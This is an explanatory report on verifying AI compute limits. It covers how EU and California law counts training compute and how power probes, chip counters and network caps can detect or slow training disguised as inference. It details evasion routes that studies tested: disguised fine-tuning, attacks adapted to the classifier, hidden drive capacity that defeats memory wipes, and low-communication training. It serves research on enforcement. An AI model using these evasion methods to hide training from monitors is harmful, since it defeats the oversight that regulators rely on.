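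### What the law counts as training

Laws that set thresholds in FLOP need a rule for counting this generation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, warned that synthetic data and self-play (in which a model improves by competing against itself) depend heavily on inference-style computation and make the stages of a model's life harder to separate. It recommended that regulators count all computation that contributes directly to changing the weights, with specific exclusions.

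Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer deciding whether a model poses systemic risk should count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. For other models, it should count only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The guidelines set out how the Commission will apply the law, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

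Under the broader definition, the forward passes that generate private synthetic data count, even for data that the developer throws away. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count all 100. Companies may find this hard to track, since parts of one synthetic dataset can end up in several models. The Commission leaves out the compute for:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
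- training the teacher model in distillation
- training reward models, which score rollouts
- evaluations and failed experiments
- recomputing activations to save memory

INTELLECT-3's first fine-tuning stage used 217 billion tokens. These rules count the 1.6×10^22 FLOP used to train on those tokens but not the similar amount used to generate them, because the datasets are public. If Prime Intellect had generated the same text privately, the count would have roughly doubled. Read literally, the rules let a company lower its total by publishing its synthetic data. The exclusion for teacher models matters more, because a model can fall below the threshold even if it learned from one far above it.

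The Commission's instructions for counting compute don't mention rollouts. Rollouts are synthetic text on which the model trains, and developers seldom publish them, so the broader definition appears to include them, including discarded ones. It is less clear whether the narrower definition does. A developer could argue that only the update changes the weights directly, while a regulator could reply that the update can't be computed until the model writes its answers.

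The rules for later modifications depend on who makes them. If the original developer trains the model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the compute to its total. If another company modifies the model independently, its duties depend on the one-third rule, which compares the compute used for the modification with the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The Commission chose a relative limit because larger models need more compute to learn from the same amount of new data. In 2025, it acknowledged that few modifications might reach the limit yet.

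California's rule is shorter. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Rollouts are part of reinforcement learning, so they presumably count. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a company could argue that generating a dataset is neither training nor a modification.

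It is also uncertain whose compute counts. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's open model must count the compute used in that model's original training. If so, the law might cover Airbnb for adapting Alibaba's Qwen to customer service. If not, companies such as Cursor could offer models near the frontier with little oversight. He suggests counting the original training but applying the law only to companies with a substantial AI development business. He also thinks the state may need to count the teacher model's compute in distillation. By January 1, 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes in the definitions to the legislature.

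### One total, with and without rollouts

Pretraining the example model with 10^11 weights took 6×10^24 FLOP. Suppose its developer then trains it with reinforcement learning on 1.5×10^12 tokens of rollouts, which takes 9×10^23 FLOP for the updates. The total depends on whether the compute used to generate rollouts is counted and on how many rollouts the developer discarded.

| FLOP | Rollouts not counted | Rollouts counted, none discarded | Rollouts counted at INTELLECT-2's ratio |
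|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6×10^24 | 6×10^24 | 6×10^24 |
| Updates | 9×10^23 | 9×10^23 | 9×10^23 |
| Rollouts | – | 3×10^23 | 4.05×10^24 |
| Total | 6.9×10^24 | 7.2×10^24 | 1.1×10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining | 15% | 20% | 83% |

Only the last total exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. The last total is 59% higher than the first, so leaving out the rollouts would cause a larger error than the Commission accepts.

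If a different company did the reinforcement learning, the one-third rule would apply, and again only the last column would exceed the limit. The original model is below 10^25 FLOP, so the narrower definition seems to apply to that comparison. The company's duties would then depend on whether generating a rollout contributes "directly" to an update.

The Commission also allows developers to estimate training compute with the formula 6ND. A developer that enters only the tokens it trained on will get the first total, and so will an auditor who sees only the training chips' records. The auditor needs records from the machines that generated the rollouts, including the rollouts the developer discarded, to find out which of the other two totals is right.

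## Can power and chip measurements tell training from inference?

Every computation draws current, warms the chip and moves data, even if the operator keeps false records of it. These effects can form a workload signature, a physical pattern that marks one kind of work. Several studies from 2026 measured how well such signatures separate training from inference, including training that the researchers disguised.

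### Candidate signatures

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rated how feasible it would be to build a check on each difference between training and inference. They assumed a verifier with strong political will and a well-resourced state on the other side. "High" means they know of no major technical obstacle, "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably supply what is missing within a year, and "Low" means there are severe technical or political obstacles.

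| Signature | How training should differ | Feasibility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between servers | copies of the model exchange gradients | High | newer training methods may need much less traffic |
| Changes to weights in memory | values keep changing | Medium | unclear how to monitor, or how reliably |
| Use of the arithmetic units | busier than in decode | Medium | an operator could imitate inference at moderate cost |
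| Power draw | follows the use of the arithmetic units | Medium | same as above |
| Number of chips on one job | thousands, for many days | Low | one operator can divide a large job into small ones |
| Numerical precision | supposedly higher | Low | developers already train at low precision |

Changes to the weights define training, but nobody has a ready way to monitor them. Traffic between servers is much easier to measure, but it reveals only jobs that span several servers. Fine-tuning that fits on one chip sends no gradients to other chips, so for small jobs the verifier has to rely mostly on how much power the chip draws and how busy it is.

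Scher and Thiergart doubted that those two signals would hold up against a state determined to cheat. They guessed that an operator could make training look like inference by slowing it by around 20%. To make the signals more robust, they proposed recording signatures in advance. An inspector would read the code while the operator ran its approved work, record the chips' power and traffic, and afterwards check only that the readings stayed close to the recordings. They rated this "High" and thought it would take less than two years. They did not know how stable the signatures would be or how an inspector could be sure of seeing the real code.

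### Why the optimizer update stands out

In the forward and backward passes, large matrix multiplications keep the arithmetic units busy, and the chip's current stays high and fairly even. The optimizer update, which inference doesn't have, does only a few operations per weight, but it must fetch each weight, its gradient and its running averages from memory and then write the results back. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this stage. The arithmetic units are mostly idle, so the current drops briefly and fluctuates at lower frequencies than during the passes.

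The size of this signal depends on how many weights change. Updating a small adapter moves very little data, so the drop in current is much shorter than in full fine-tuning.

### Nine counters on the chip

Software can take nine basic readings from NVIDIA's chips without noticeably slowing them: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received. Rahman and Tajdari collected all nine once a second on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre processor. Their 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours and consisted of 867 runs of training (421 of them disguised), 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. A random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, classified 30-second stretches of readings as training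 or not.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Its accuracy was also above 99% each time Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, so a verifier might not need a separate classifier for every new chip.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and refitting the classifier to catch them. New disguises often worked at first. In the second round, a classifier fitted only to undisguised work missed some of them completely. Once the classifier had been fitted to a disguise, it caught it every time, so performance on unseen disguises matters more. On those, it averaged 95.2% when the attacker had no knowledge of the classifier. In the final round, the attacker knew how the previous classifier worked, and detection of unseen disguises ranged from 43% to 87%.

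The classifier caught at least 99.6% of attempts to hide training across several chips, partly because chips that train together exchange data in recognisable patterns. This helps enforce a limit on very large runs, which need many chips, but small fine-tuning jobs leave fewer traces.

### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured one signal from outside the chip instead of nine from inside it. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single NVIDIA H200 and took about 10 million readings a second in five-second recordings. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work and 680 of disguised training. The ordinary work covered seventeen language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 non-AI tasks.

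The detector first decides whether the chip is doing AI work, and then whether that work is training. On models it had not seen before, it told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 92% even with only one in every 256 readings, because almost all the useful signal lies below 20 kHz. A verifier could therefore use slower and presumably cheaper equipment.

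All the inference in these recordings was prefill, so the 97% figure doesn't cover decode. Prefill is probably harder than decode to tell from training because it is closer to the forward pass, but a real service does both, often at the same time.

### Fine-tuning disguised as serving

An operator that has declared a group of chips for serving customers could use some of their time to fine-tune a model. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of disguising such training as inference. For each disguise, they used a detector trained on the other three but not on that one. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, small adapter updates mixed with real inference, 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Rahman and Tajdari's lowest score, about 43%, was for the same kind of work.

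Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the optimizer update directly, as a short, deep, mostly low-frequency drop in current. With this rule, the detector caught the mixed adapter updates at least 98% of the time. Even when the detector was trained without any disguised examples, the rule raised its detection rate from 30–74% to 90–100%, so knowing what causes the signal helped more than training on other disguises. They set the rule's threshold so that it flagged none of the ordinary inference recordings used to set it, but it raised some false alarms on held-out recordings.

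The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures, more than the 20% that Scher and Thiergart had guessed. If the same losses applied to large runs, training Llama 3 70B on nearly 19,000 chips would take 24 to 55 days instead of 17. The fine-tuning job from the first section, which takes one chip about three days, would take four to ten. That delay would matter to a developer racing to release a frontier model, but someone who wants a single fine-tuned model can easily wait another week. If customers pay for the inference run in between, the lost time also isn't all wasted.

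The detection rates apply to recordings of a few seconds, and a three-day job contains more than 50,000 five-second stretches. Even a detector that caught half of them would flag the job thousands of times. The operator would still escape if the detector flagged legitimate serving so often that nobody investigated, or if it missed one particular model nearly every time.

### Recording only the permitted work

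The classifiers above learn from examples of training, so they can miss training that is disguised in a new way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested Scher and Thiergart's suggested alternative, a detector that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The permitted work was decode, prefill and idling, and the language model had only 168 million weights.

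Kimpson used an isolation forest, a program that splits data at random many times and treats a point as unusual if it takes few splits to separate it from the rest. Kimpson trained it on five-second windows from one set of permitted recordings, then set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows in a second set exceeded. On a separate test day, the monitor checked a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

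Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training among the serving on that day, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor found them all, at a median of 3 seconds after the first training step, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. In 47 cases, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as found because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes.

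The result is impressive for a detector given no examples of training, but Kimpson's recordings did not include small adapter updates mixed with inference, the hardest case in the other two studies. His disguises also did not adapt to the monitor, whereas an intelligent opponent's would.

Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's detectors from their published recordings and tested them on his own. The version trained only on ordinary workloads flagged 2.4% of legitimate prefill, but it missed one of three disguised training runs completely. The version also trained on disguised workloads caught all three runs but flagged 100% of the prefill. The comparison is rough because the two studies sampled and filtered the current differently, but it suggests that making a detector more sensitive to disguised training can make it useless on a chip that mostly processes prompts.

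An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip is doing something its operator did not declare. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and the score did not show whether the work was training. The operator must therefore declare every kind of work in advance, which is simple for a service built on one model but much harder for a cloud company with thousands of customers. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

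### False alarms across a data centre

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds rare. If the rate carried over to 100,000 chips, inspectors would receive

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400 alarms an hour.

If each took ten minutes to clear, about 1,900 inspectors would have to be at work at any moment.

The true figure could be far higher or lower. Kimpson's 8.8 hours consisted of 8.35 hours of idling, when the one alarm occurred, and only 28 minutes of decode, with no alarms. That is too little decode to show that its alarm rate is low. The 95% upper limit is 6.3 alarms an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. The test day contained no prefill outside the hidden episodes, so the rate for prefill is unknown.

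Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06% false-positive rate leads to a similar problem. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 chips are secretly training. In a single 30-second window, the classifier would flag 99 of them and about 3,060 chips doing legitimate work, so only 3% of the flagged chips would be training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a cloud provider to set the alarm threshold high to avoid flagging legitimate customers, but they think a regulator looking for covert training would set it lower, accepting more false alarms in order to catch every run.

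Showing that a monitor raises few enough false alarms takes many chip-hours of testing, but a verifier can collect them quickly by testing many chips at once. If a test of T chip-hours produces no false alarms, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3/T per chip-hour. To show that 100,000 chips would together raise no more than one false alarm a day, a verifier would need about 7.2 million chip-hours without a false alarm. That would take more than 800 years on one chip, but three days on all 100,000.

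The verifier can also wait for evidence to build up before it raises an alarm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, gave each new recording a p-value, roughly the share of training-free recordings that look at least as suspicious, and converted it into a multiplier:

e = 1 / (2√p).

A recording at p = 0.01 multiplies the running total by 5, and an unremarkable one at p = 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If no training is taking place, the multipliers average 1, so the chance that the total ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. Five recordings in a row at p = 0.01 bring the total to 3,125, which is enough for an alarm.

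With this method, 100,000 separately monitored chips would raise no more than about 100 false alarms before the verifier reset the totals. The guarantee holds only if a false alarm on one recording does not make a false alarm on the next more likely, and on real chips it may well do so. Kimpson's single-chip monitor flagged 9% of the idling on one day and 0.1% on another, so a chip that looks odd one day may keep looking odd for hours.

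### One meter for the whole building

The multiplier comes from a proposal to replace the thousands of probes with one meter on a data centre's power supply. Chips that train together alternate about once a second between heavy computing and exchanging gradients, which uses less power. They do this in step, so the swings in their power draw add up. Ten thousand chips produce a swing 10,000 times as large as one chip's, while unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out, so their total is only about 100 times as large. Scher and Thiergart mention that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B made the data centre's power draw jump by tens of megawatts.

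The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or one slow component holds up the others, so a test for a fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method used in sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Their method divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strongly each of 23 frequencies stands out in each frame. It then finds the highest-scoring path through the frames, subtracting a penalty for each jump between frequencies. Training produces a continuous path whose frequency changes slowly, whereas inference produces scattered peaks.

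On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only two meter readings a second. Of eight disguises, only one kind hid a large share of the recordings, up to 73% in its strongest form. With evidence accumulated over a full day, the method still detected 87% of the runs that used this kind of disguise. In an experiment with a 30-million-weight model, training with the disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same quality.

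No one has yet tried the method on a real data centre. Its model of training power rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the model of inference power themselves and have not checked it against real readings. Bulk evaluation and dedicated prefill servers may also draw power in a regular rhythm that the method would misclassify as training. Even when the simulated data centre is meant to be compliant, it uses a tenth of its AI power for small training and fine-tuning jobs, so the method is built to find one dominant run and ignore small ones. A building-wide meter could help to enforce a limit on frontier training, but it would probably miss a few fine-tuning jobs among thousands of serving chips.

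### How much computation the power allows

Checking compliance with a FLOP limit requires knowing how much training takes place, which is harder to establish than whether any does. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is a constraint no operator can avoid, because training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. But a verifier usually doesn't know how many tokens the chips have processed.

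Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work could fit under a given power reading. They describe power as

P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes and P₀ is the power used for everything else. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage. The meter reports only the total, so the same reading may come from a few expensive operations or many cheap ones.

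On NVIDIA A100s, the worst-case upper bound on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in its declared number format, so a power meter would put no useful limit on it. The actual amount may be lower, but a schedule that uses the same energy as the declared work could still hide at least 0.41 of capacity. If the verifier can rerun the declared work and impose further restrictions, the upper bound falls to 0.059.

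Even 5.9% matters in a large data centre. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s can perform about 10^22 FLOP in a week, so 10,000 can perform about 6×10^24. If the A100 result carried over, an operator could hide up to 3.7×10^23 FLOP a week and pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 for new models in less than three weeks. Energy readings can therefore only supplement other evidence about the size of a run.

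### When some training is permitted

All these detectors are designed on the assumption that any training on the monitored chips is forbidden, which is false if an agreement permits test-time training. Kimpson's experiments with flawed recordings suggest what could go wrong.

Some flaws would be obvious to any inspector. When Kimpson left idling out of the permitted recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Other flaws left the monitor unable to detect unpermitted activity, with no sign of trouble.

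| Permitted recordings | Hidden episodes found | Alarms on permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 188 of 188 | none on decode, one on idling |
| Decode only, with idling added when setting the threshold | 0 of 188 | none |

In the second case, the detector had learned only from decode, so it scored idling as unusual. Including idling when setting the threshold raised the threshold so much that the detector missed training.

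Including training among the recordings of permitted work had the same effect. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor missed every window of the disguised run that was hardest to separate from serving. When training made up 7% of the recordings that the detector learned from, the monitor no longer flagged a separate full fine-tuning run at all, although it still caught every window of adapter training. Alarms on permitted work did not increase in either case, so a lack of alarms is not evidence that the monitor works.

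Kimpson considered an operator that cheats while the inspector is recording. But under an agreement that allowed test-time training, the inspector would have to record training on purpose, because otherwise the monitor would raise an alarm whenever a model updated itself while reading a customer's document. A detector trained on those recordings would learn to accept backward passes and optimizer updates, and might then accept forbidden fine-tuning too. This is an inference from Kimpson's results, since he did not test models that update themselves during use. The damage might be limited, because the adapter result shows that the detector responds differently to different kinds of training. A model that updates a quarter of its layers every thousand tokens may have a distinct timing pattern.

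Kimpson recommends occasionally running known training to check that the monitor flags it. The sample must resemble the permitted work as closely as the hidden training would, because a monitor can recognise ordinary fine-tuning and still miss training that is better disguised. If test-time training is permitted, the closest sample would be the same procedure, with the operator keeping the new weights instead of discarding them. The current drawn during the update would be the same in both cases. Kimpson's monitor flagged every window of a training run that discarded all its updates, just as it flagged runs that kept them.

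Power measurements can therefore help show that a chip is changing weights, but not what happens to those weights next. The other detectors have the same limitation. A classifier that correctly labels test-time training as training does not help a verifier decide whether that training was permitted, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their building-wide method would also react to permitted fine-tuning. An agreement that allows deployed models to learn would probably have to confine them to designated chips and require other checks on those chips. Verifiers could then keep treating any weight update that power monitors detect elsewhere as suspicious.

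### Who controls the sensor

The evidence so far comes from small set-ups. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single H200, Kimpson also used one with a tiny model, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at a time. None of the three studies reports results for fine-tuning that uses only forward passes.

Signatures may also change from day to day. Kimpson found that a detector fitted to four minutes of decode from one day flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Recordings from several days gave much steadier results, so an inspector would have to visit more than once, and probably again whenever the operator changed its models or software.

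Another weakness of the chip's own counters is that the operator's software reads them. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections their method needs when the operator owns the hardware. The monitoring program must get its readings by a route the operator can't alter, the hardware must sign them so that nobody can substitute old readings from innocent work, and the chip must confirm that the monitoring program itself is genuine.

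An outside probe avoids that problem but creates practical ones. Gargiulo and Kulp expect inspectors to need physical access to the machines and probably a continuous presence on site. The verifier would have to protect the probes against tampering and, for chip-level monitoring, install one on every chip. Data centres also use equipment to shield the grid from sudden changes in load. This equipment could smooth away the signal before it reached a building-wide meter, so the meter would have to sit between the equipment and the chips.

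A verifier could compare readings from both kinds of sensor. An operator forging the counters would then have to make them agree with a meter it did not control. Rahman and Tajdari checked one desktop computer's power readings against a household smart plug for 49 workloads.

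## Can a data centre be limited so that it can only run inference?

A verifier that relies on power meters or chip counters has to judge from each reading whether a chip is training. An alternative is to build the data centre so that large training runs go very slowly, even if nobody detects them. Chips that train together exchange far more data than chips that serve customers, so limiting that exchange should slow training much more than inference.

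The limits don't have to stop training completely, because some chips will escape any agreement. The AI Futures Project's Plan A assumes that inspectors trace 98.5% of existing chips. If limits made training on those chips 66 times slower, a cheater could do about as much training on all the traced chips as on the hidden 1.5%, and stricter limits would bring diminishing returns. If training were only ten times slower, the traced chips could still do more than six times as much training as the hidden ones. At the optimistic end of Plan A's estimates, only 0.1% of the world's AI computing power stays unmonitored, and then it would be worth slowing training about a thousandfold.

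### Two networks

Chips in an AI data centre sit in racks, and two networks connect the racks. The backend network links the racks at very high speed. It carries gradients during training and sometimes KV caches during inference. The frontend network carries prompts and answers, and occasionally model weights when the operator loads a new model. Plan A would physically remove the backend network and cap the traffic on the frontend network.

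Scher and Thiergart described the same idea in 2024, with groups of 128 chips that have fast internal links but only enough outside bandwidth for text. Inference can still run under this limit because one modern rack can hold a whole model. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from the verification startup Lucid Computing, uses the example of a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 chips with 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. A model with 6 trillion weights takes up 6 terabytes in 8-bit form, which leaves more than 7 terabytes for caches. Operators that now send caches between racks would have to rewrite their software to keep each conversation in one rack.

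Removing the backend network achieves little without the cap. By a rough estimate, the frontend network of such a rack can carry about a terabyte a second, a quarter of what the backend carries. The gradient of a model with 10^12 weights (one trillion) takes up one terabyte in 8-bit form, so it would cross the frontend in about a second, while a training step takes around ten. With a cap of 10 megabytes per second (MB/s) on each rack, sending the gradient takes

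10^12 / 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

Ordinary training exchanges gradients at every step, so each ten-second step would take more than a day.

### How much traffic inference needs

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, proposes a much lower cap of 0.1 MB/s per rack. It bases this on Google, which processed 480 trillion tokens a month in late 2025 and owned chips equivalent to about 3 million H100s. At 100 H100s per rack, each rack averaged about 6,000 tokens a second, or 20 to 25 kilobytes a second. But this average includes any chips that were idle or training. Lucid calculates that a GB200 rack working at full speed could take in 450,000 tokens a second, which is 1.8 MB/s of plain text, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and formatting. A rack that busy would fit within a cap of 10 MB/s but would be throttled by a cap of 0.1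 MB/s.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two machines with two A100 chips each. Training language models produced an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, whereas answering text requests produced about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, with peaks of about 0.7 megabytes. Five-second video clips produced less traffic than images because each clip took so long to compute. Loading the model briefly exceeded the limit, which a verifier could handle by letting weights in only through a server that checks them against the approved ones.

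The video result may not hold for a full rack, because 72 faster chips would finish clips far more often. Incoming video is even harder to fit under a cap, because an agent that watches a computer screen, or a robot with a camera, needs a continuous stream. At 5 megabits a second, a common rate for high-definition video, sixteen streams would fill a cap of 10 MB/s, while a rack can handle more than a thousand text conversations at once. Lucid estimates that requests with many images could need 30 to 60 MB/s and recommends a cap of 125 MB/s in each direction. Raising the cap to let video in also lets new weights in faster, which helps an operator that trains a model elsewhere and wants these racks to generate its rollouts.

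Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor ran as a program on the operator's own machines, and they say it is trivial to spoof. A dependable cap needs a physical device on the cable and assurance that no other cable or radio link exists. Lucid expects this to take cameras, special enclosures and random inspections.

### Training with little communication

Developers can also train with much less traffic between groups of chips. In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each group separately trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps. It then sends the other groups the change in its weights, called a pseudo-gradient. The groups average these changes, update the shared model and begin again. The copies diverge between exchanges, but usually not so much that averaging stops working.

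Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a model with 8 billion weights this way, with the machines exchanging updates every 500 steps. Total traffic between the machines fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run easily, because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB/s. A hard cap would have removed the spikes by stretching out the transfers. At 1 MB/s, 100 gigabytes takes more than a day to pass through one link.

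SparseLoCo also compresses the pseudo-gradients by sending only a small part of each. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest example, a model with 72 billion weights trained by volunteers who used ordinary internet connections and could join or leave as they liked. The model performs about as well as conventionally trained models of similar size. The participants exchanged updates every 30 steps, compressed to 1/146 of their size as 32-bit numbers.

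Applied to a model with 10^12 weights, the same settings give an update of

4 × 10^12 / 146 ≈ 2.7×10^10 bytes, or 27 gigabytes.

At 10 MB/s, a rack needs about 46 minutes to send the data for one exchange. If a step takes ten seconds, the 30 steps between exchanges take five minutes, so the cap would make training about ten times slower. That slowdown is far too small by the yardstick of the hidden chips.

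The estimate may be much too low for a frontier training run. *Covenant-72B* had about 20 participants, while a frontier data centre would have thousands of racks, and averaging that many separate copies of the model may work much less well. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to receive updates. Unless a machine outside the racks combined the updates first, each of 20 racks would have to download the other 19 updates separately. An exchange would then take over 14 hours, and training would be more than 170 times slower. The quality loss is uncertain too, because nobody trained the same 72-billion-weight model conventionally for comparison. The original SparseLoCo experiments did make that comparison and found no loss, but they used a model with only 2 billion weights, 16 copies and much milder compression.

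However, methods of this kind are improving, and each improvement weakens the cap. Parties to an agreement would have to keep testing the cap against the best published method and lower it when necessary, but they could lower it only until it started to interfere with serving.

### Models that fit in one rack

Lucid Computing arrives at a much larger slowdown, at least 350-fold, even though its cap is more than twelve times looser. The difference comes mainly from the size of the model. Lucid considers an operator that wants to train a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times as many as the model its racks serve. Even at only 8 bytes per weight, training it takes 480 terabytes, the fast memory of about 36 racks. DiLoCo assumes that each group of chips with fast links can hold a complete copy of the model. If a copy is spread over 36 racks, the racks have to exchange intermediate results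 through the capped links for every token.

The design also includes a router that sends each incoming request to a randomly chosen rack. This barely affects customers, but a rack that needs to pass its results to one particular rack will usually reach a different one. The restriction works only if auditors decide which racks share a router. If the operator decided, the slowdown in training could fall to about 25-fold. Lucid took these figures from an analysis by an AI model, Claude, which was told to favour the operator wherever an assumption was doubtful. The analysis gives central estimates of a 1,000- to 10,000-fold slowdown. At the time of writing, Lucid had not built the system.

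The cap restricts training far less for a smaller model. At 8 bytes per weight, training a model with 10^12 weights needs 8 terabytes of memory, which fits in one rack. At 125 MB/s, the rack could send its 27-gigabyte update in under four minutes, less time than it took to compute the update. Lucid states that its estimate does not cover models that fit in one rack, or fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a rack.

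No cap slows a rack that trains by itself. By Lucid's figures, a rack can perform about 2.9×10^17 training FLOP a second. In four days it would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for altering an existing model, and in 40 days it would pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP for new models. Even at half that speed, it would pass the first limit in eight days. A cap is therefore suited to enforcing a rule against training larger models than the current frontier, but it would enforce the MIRI draft poorly. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* also doubts that the cap would hold back reinforcement learning, because so much of reinforcement learning is inference.

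### Erasing the memory

Regular memory wipes could stop a rack from building up a new model by itself. The operator erases everything that stores data, including the chips' fast memory, the ordinary memory and the disks, and then reloads an approved model. Any training progress that hasn't been copied off the rack by then is lost. The verifier needs proof that the operator erased everything, and can't rely on reports from the operator's machines.

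The usual solution, called a proof of secure erasure, is to make the operator fill the memory with new data. The verifier sends a short random seed. The machine uses it to compute a long series of values, called labels, and writes one to each memory location. The verifier then asks for the labels at random locations. A machine that kept its old data has no room for all the labels, so it will soon fail to produce one.

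The machine could cheat by discarding labels and recomputing them on request, so recomputing has to take longer than reading. Each label is a hash, a scrambled number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ)).

Here n is the label's position in the series, and p₁ to pₖ are the positions of the earlier labels used to compute it. Recomputing one missing label means recomputing many others first. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, gives figures for a server with H200 chips. The server's processor can compute about 40,900 hashes in a millisecond, the time allowed for an answer, so the firm arranged the labels so that recomputing one takes at least 65,536 hashes. The operator also has to fill all the devices at the same time, or it could move data from one to another ahead of the wipe.

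Amodo first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, and erased more than 1.9 of its 2 gigabytes of memory along with an attached drive. It then measured the speed on its H200 server and calculated that wiping one GB200 tray, not counting disks, would take about 43 minutes. Disks take much longer. A one-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 MB/s averaged only about 160 MB/s once its fast cache was full, and took an hour and 35 minutes to wipe. At that rate, wiping a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage would take about 24 hours. Both GB200 figures are extrapolations, and Amodo has corrected its calculation once after finding that it had left out part of the security requirement.

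The wipe also misses the spare capacity in solid-state drives, which the host computer can't normally address. By one reading of Amodo's estimates, this totals about 110 terabytes in a full rack, enough for more than 500 copies of the example model with 10^11 weights. An operator able to reprogram its drives could use this space, so the wipe would fail against a state. Keeping the drives outside the racks would remove both the hidden space and most of the 24 hours. Amodo lists this, and writing to several drives in parallel, as future work.

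Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* still lists memory wipes among the firm's current projects, along with a pilot on a rack of H200s that will record traffic and recompute outputs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that the firm has also built a prototype that caps the traffic of single trays. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* tests how fast various processors can fingerprint the data crossing a link. Lucid runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

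How often a rack needs wiping depends on the cap, because the cap limits how much new material can enter between wipes:

new data ≤ cap × time between wipes.

At 10 MB/s with a daily wipe, 864 gigabytes can arrive between wipes, over four times the size of the example model's weights. At 0.1 MB/s with a wipe every five minutes, only 30 megabytes can. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* proposes wiping every few minutes, so that even a small 3-gigabyte model could not arrive in time. It also proposes that each wipe cover more than 99.99% of memory, since 0.01% of a large rack's memory is nearly 2 gigabytes, enough to hold a small model. The paper says this may be impractical. A 43-minute wipe once a day takes up 3% of a rack's working time, but a rack that needed such a wipe every few minutes would have no time left to serve users.

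### Chips with a built-in model

A more drastic limit is to build the model into the chip, as the company Taalas does. An operator can't train such a model on the chip or replace it with another, so a verifier that inspected the chip's design would know which model it runs. The cap and the wipes would matter much less, because the chip would have nowhere to store new weights.

Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips, and chips restricted to selected AI activities, among the verification tools whose development has to start early. Both categories are broader than a chip with one fixed model, since an inference-only chip might accept any weights the operator loads.

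Every new model would need new chips, so a company couldn't correct a dangerous fault in the weights without replacing hardware, and Cursor's five-hour retraining cycle would be impossible. Chips with fixed weights would suit a model that people want to run for years, such as an older open model that a verifier has approved for unlimited inference. They would not stop the model from learning through notes or examples in the prompt. If a chip had separate memory for adapters, the verifier would also have to control what went into it.

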